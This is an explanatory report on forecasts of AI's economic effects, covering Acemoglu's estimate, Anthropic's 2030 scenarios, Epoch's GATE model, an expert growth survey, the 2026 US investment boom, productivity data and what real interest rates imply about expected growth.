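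| Work AI could help with | Part of it where using AI pays | Saving in total cost | TFP gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.07 points |
| 40% | 50% | 25% | 0.5 points |
| 60% | 80% | 27% | 1.3 points |

Acemoglu's inputs now look low for what AI can do. The 23 percent came from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to build and train a separate system for each use. A general-purpose model needs much less of that work. The 27 percent came from experiments with early AI assistants. But *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in mid-2026 firms used AI for only about 10 percent of what it could do, which is lower than Acemoglu's 23 percent.

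Other estimates reach higher. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a 2023 forecast of 1.5 extra percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and one of 2.8 points from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) reports an OECD range of 0.2 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth a year. The top of that range requires AI to become more capable and to spread as fast as mobile phones did.

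Even 1.3 points would be a large change for rich countries, since G7 labour productivity grew by only 0.6 percent a year in 2014–23. But the formula describes a one-time rise in the level of productivity, and Aghion and Bunel expect the growth gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and three co-authors published their scenarios through the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. They multiply much the same quantities as Acemoglu but use a wide range of values. The model covers the American economy and compares GDP in 2030 with what it would have been without AI.

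| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that part | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, except that the gain arrives by 2030 instead of over a decade. In the extreme scenario, each input is two to four times as high, but the TFP gain is about 19 times as large.

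GDP rises by more than TFP because firms add capital. In the extreme scenario, they have 56 percent more of it by 2030 than they would without AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital respond more strongly than past saving rates would allow over five years. They argue that companies can raise money for computing worldwide and build it in a year or two. If capital responded only a third as strongly, GDP would gain 21 percent instead of 32.

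The scenarios are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached. They stop at 2030, mainly because the model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI affects only cognitive jobs. The model also leaves out most of the feedback from research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent, because physical tasks hold research back and the model omits some of the links between research and automation that could make growth explode. According to the interactive version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside reviewer thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment.

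Growth of 15 percent in a single year says little about whether an acceleration would last. AI's reach and use both follow S-shaped curves in the model, and AI can never do more than the 62 percent of human work that belongs to cognitive jobs. Extending the extreme scenario's curves beyond 2030 shows what this implies:

| Year to the start of | Human work done with AI | Rise during the year |
|---|---|---|
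| 2030 | 30% | 13 points |
| 2032 | 51% | 9 points |
| 2034 | 60% | 3 points |
| 2035 | 61% | 1 point |

AI would be spreading fastest around when the scenario ends. Growth would then slow unless AI kept getting much better at the tasks it already did, robots extended it to physical work, or research sped up. The 15 percent growth could be the peak of a large one-time rise in output or an early stage of explosive growth, and the model includes too little to distinguish between them.

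Anthropic also sells AI and may benefit if people expect dramatic effects. However, the co-authors include Charles Jones, who stresses weak links in his own work, and they have published their inputs so that anyone can change them.

### What drives growth in GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model (Erdil, Besiroglu and others, 2025) includes the feedback that the Anthropic scenarios leave out. In GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, investment and technology are endogenous, meaning that they depend on what happens in the economy instead of following a fixed path.

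In GATE, spending on chips and research increases effective computing, which allows AI to do a larger share of tasks. Automating those tasks raises output, some of which pays for more chips, other capital and research. The model solves for the mix of consumption and investment that makes people best off over time.

Much of the high growth comes from treating AI workers as something the economy can build, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's own arguments for explosive growth. Investors in the model also expect the boom, so they save and invest much more than people do now, which speeds up growth as it does in the AK model.

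GATE also assumes, less visibly, that enough computing eventually makes every task automatable. Weak links can therefore slow growth only for a while, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's simulations some could last forever. GATE has no separate obstacle for tasks that need better robots instead of more computing. It does include costs for expanding investment quickly, but these only delay the boom.

Actual investors are not spending as though they expect such returns. Annual capital spending on AI-related goods and services has risen by about 1.2 percent of GDP since early 2020, compared with 1.5 percent over the equivalent period of the 1990s internet boom, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*. Investors may be too cautious, or unable to find enough chips and power. But GATE's growth rates depend on a shift of output into investment, and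 that shift has barely begun.

### What economists and other forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked people for their own forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. The participants were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They forecast American growth on their overall view of the future, and then under three assumptions about AI in 2030:

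- With slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

In each case AI has to be as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

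The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, averaged over the five years before each date. The last column gives the typical respondent's low and high estimates. Respondents saw a 10 percent chance that growth would fall below their low estimate and a 10 percent chance that it would exceed their high one.

| Group | 2030, overall view | 2050, overall view | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, rapid AI progress (range) |
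|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

For 2030 under rapid progress, economists' growth forecasts ranged from 1.2 to 5.5 percent and superforecasters' from 2.0 to 6.0 percent. The economists' pooled overall forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.7 to 4.6 percent. Every group's median was far below 30 percent, although some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent.

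The economists expect labour productivity to accelerate more than GDP, because they expect fewer people to work. Under rapid progress, their median forecast for labour productivity growth is 3.2 percent a year in 2030 and 4.0 percent in 2050, compared with 1.9 percent in 2025. Growth at about double the 2025 rate by 2050 would be a sustained but not explosive acceleration. Their overall forecast, 2.0 percent in 2030 and 2.5 percent in 2050, is also a mild acceleration.

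The economists forecast growth of only 3.5 percent in a world where machines surpass people at most tasks, mainly because they expected adoption to be slow and uneven. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

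The economists' forecast is close to what the Anthropic scenarios would give with slower adoption. If the 32 percent gain in the extreme scenario took twenty years, it would add about 1.4 points a year, bringing total growth to 3.4 percent. So the forecast makes sense if even very capable AI causes one large, slow rise in output, but it would be far too low if AI also sped up research and multiplied the AI workforce.

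Karger and his co-authors conclude that experts disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes 5.2 percent as the share of variance due to disagreement about capabilities. But the three AI scenarios describe 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two people who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different progress over the next twenty years, and the calculation counts that as disagreement about economics. The share due to disagreement about capabilities is therefore probably larger.

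The survey also has limits. Karger's team contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The team weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to compensate, but weighting cannot correct for an unusual interest in AI among those who agreed to take part. The survey closed before most of 2026's advances in AI.

Survey forecasts of growth depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In August 2026, Korinek and his colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They fed each person's answers into their model, and the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030. The public in Karger's survey, asked directly about growth, forecast 2.4 percent. The surveys covered different people at different times, and the first figure is for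 a single year while the second is a five-year average. But the gap still suggests that many people do not connect their expectations for AI with their expectations for the economy, or that the model overstates how much AI use raises output.

### The investment boom of 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which revised an earlier estimate of 3.4 percent. The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent. Quarterly rates are erratic, though. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports growth of 2.2 percent in the second quarter and only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

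Data centre construction was part of the reason. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and total business investment at 12.7 percent. These figures exaggerate the effect on GDP, because the United States imports much of the equipment. If a company buys $100 million of foreign chips, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, because GDP counts only domestic production. If the company also pays American builders $30 million for the data centre, GDP rises by $30 million.

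Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to US GDP growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. This comparison does not separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, which relies more on American workers and would add to the total. Analysts quoted in a Russian newspaper article, Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), put the subtraction at about 1.5 percentage points of annual growth. The article concludes that AI is holding growth back, but it leaves out the matching investment, which adds to GDP. Buying the machines probably had close to zero direct effect on growth, and the whole build-out probably added a modest amount.

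It may also have had indirect effects in both directions. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* attributes much of the rise in consumer spending to households that gained from the stock market, and argues that AI projects are taking construction workers and money away from other investment. Construction of business structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and housing investment is also falling. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the net effect.

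An investment boom raises growth only while spending is rising as a share of output. Suppose an economy spends 1 percent of its output on data centres, all of it on domestic goods, and raises that to 3 percent over two years. This adds about a percentage point to growth in each year if other spending doesn't fall. If the share then stays at 3 percent, the boost to growth ends, even though the country is still building three times as much as before. If the share returns to 1 percent, growth is lower while it falls. The boom has a lasting effect on output only if people and firms use the data centres to produce more.

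Rising equipment prices are another reason for caution. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, according to The National Memo, after falling for decades. In models with explosive growth, that growth depends on computing becoming abundant and cheap. New chip factories could end the shortage, but for now demand is growing faster than supply.

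### Whether productivity has sped up

Output per hour is a better indicator of a lasting effect. In American businesses outside farming, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter and by 2.1 percent over the year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. These figures predate the upward revision to GDP, which could add 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points to the yearly rate.

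Growth of 2.2 percent has left output per hour about 5 percent higher than the old trend would have. But that rate is ordinary by the standards of the past 150 years and slower than in the computer boom of 1995–2004.

The timing of the productivity improvement also fits AI poorly. US productivity grew by 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025 on revised figures, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Parkiet. Growth slowed while AI became more capable and more firms adopted it, which makes it hard to credit AI with the whole improvement since 2019. The slowdown does not show that AI is useless, because yearly figures are noisy and firms that are reorganising may look less productive at first.

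The starting values in the Anthropic model give a rough estimate of how much AI could have contributed. By the model's estimates, AI could affect 14 percent of human work in mid-2026, people used it for 10 percent of that work, and it raised productivity there by 35 to 57 percent. Given labour's 60 percent share of income, that raises TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total. Even if extra capital doubled the effect, AI would explain less than a fifth of the 5 percent gain. Some reviewers thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible in the data. But AI's use would have to be several times as wide, or its benefits several times as large, to explain most of the gain.

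Labour's share of business output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation models predict a falling share, but it was falling long before generative AI. The current data fit the early years of all three Anthropic scenarios about equally well, because the scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and hardly diverge before 2028.

### What interest rates say about expected growth

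Interest rates depend partly on what people expect, unlike output data, which describe the past. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish use interest rates to test whether investors expect transformative AI.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. They would rather spend today and may even want to borrow. Lenders then have to offer a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, to attract savings. A standard formula for the real rate is:

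r = i + γ × g

Here g is the expected growth of consumption per person, i measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If i is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent.

A serious risk that AI will kill everyone would also raise real interest rates, because people would save less for a future they might not see. High rates therefore cannot show whether investors expect faster growth or extinction, but low long-term rates would suggest that they expect neither soon. Chow and his co-authors support the link between growth and rates with data from several countries, where higher long-run growth forecasts go with higher real rates.

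The test is less sensitive when investors are unsure whether growth will explode. A bond pays a fixed sum, which is worth little to people who have become rich through explosive growth but keeps its usual value if growth stays normal. A 10 percent chance of explosive growth therefore cannot reduce the bond's value by more than about 10 percent. The table applies this to a ten-year bond, with γ set to 1. In the explosive case, consumption grows by 2 percent a year for four years and 30 percent a year for the next six.

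| Chance of explosive growth | Rise in the ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 points |
| 25% | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 5.1 points |
| 100% | 16 points |

If investors were confident of explosive growth by the early 2030s, interest rates would be obviously higher. A 10 percent chance of explosive growth would affect rates about as much as a guaranteed rise in ordinary growth of less than one percentage point.

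The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to autumn 2026, according to The National Memo. The rise would have been much larger if investors considered explosive growth likely, though it would fit a belief that there is a small chance of it. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab likewise counted real interest rates as only mild evidence of transformation.

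The rise has other possible causes. The yield is not adjusted for inflation, and Brown reports that consumer prices in October were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier. If expected annual inflation rose by half a percentage point, the real rate rose by only half a point. The National Memo describes AI spending as the generally accepted explanation, but suggests that investors may expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep its rates higher for a while.

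Public borrowing could also explain part of the rise in interest rates. Military spending has been growing at a double-digit rate because of the war with Iran. If the government borrows to fund it, it has to offer investors a higher return on its bonds, whatever they think about AI. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete for the same savings. AI investment would then raise rates even if nobody expected faster growth for the economy as a whole, since each company needs to expect only that its own project will be profitable.

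Using yields on inflation-protected bonds could remove the effect of expected inflation. Central bank policy mostly affects rates over the next few years, so a rise in the real rate that investors expect for the late 2030s would be better evidence of expected growth than a rise in near-term rates. Lasting government deficits could also raise the later rate, however.

Fear of AI could instead lower interest rates. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower in 2030 than they would be without AI, and almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. People who expect this may save more, even if they also expect GDP to soar. The formula assumes that the typical saver shares in the boom. If a small group received most of the gains, interest rates could stay fairly low even if growth accelerated sharply.

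That scenario also shows how inconsistent a growth forecast can be with the theory of interest rates. The return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent while GDP growth rises by 13 points. With γ at 1, the formula would give a return of almost 20 percent if people expected such growth to continue. Korinek and his co-authors acknowledge that their model does not connect growth and interest rates and say that a future version will.
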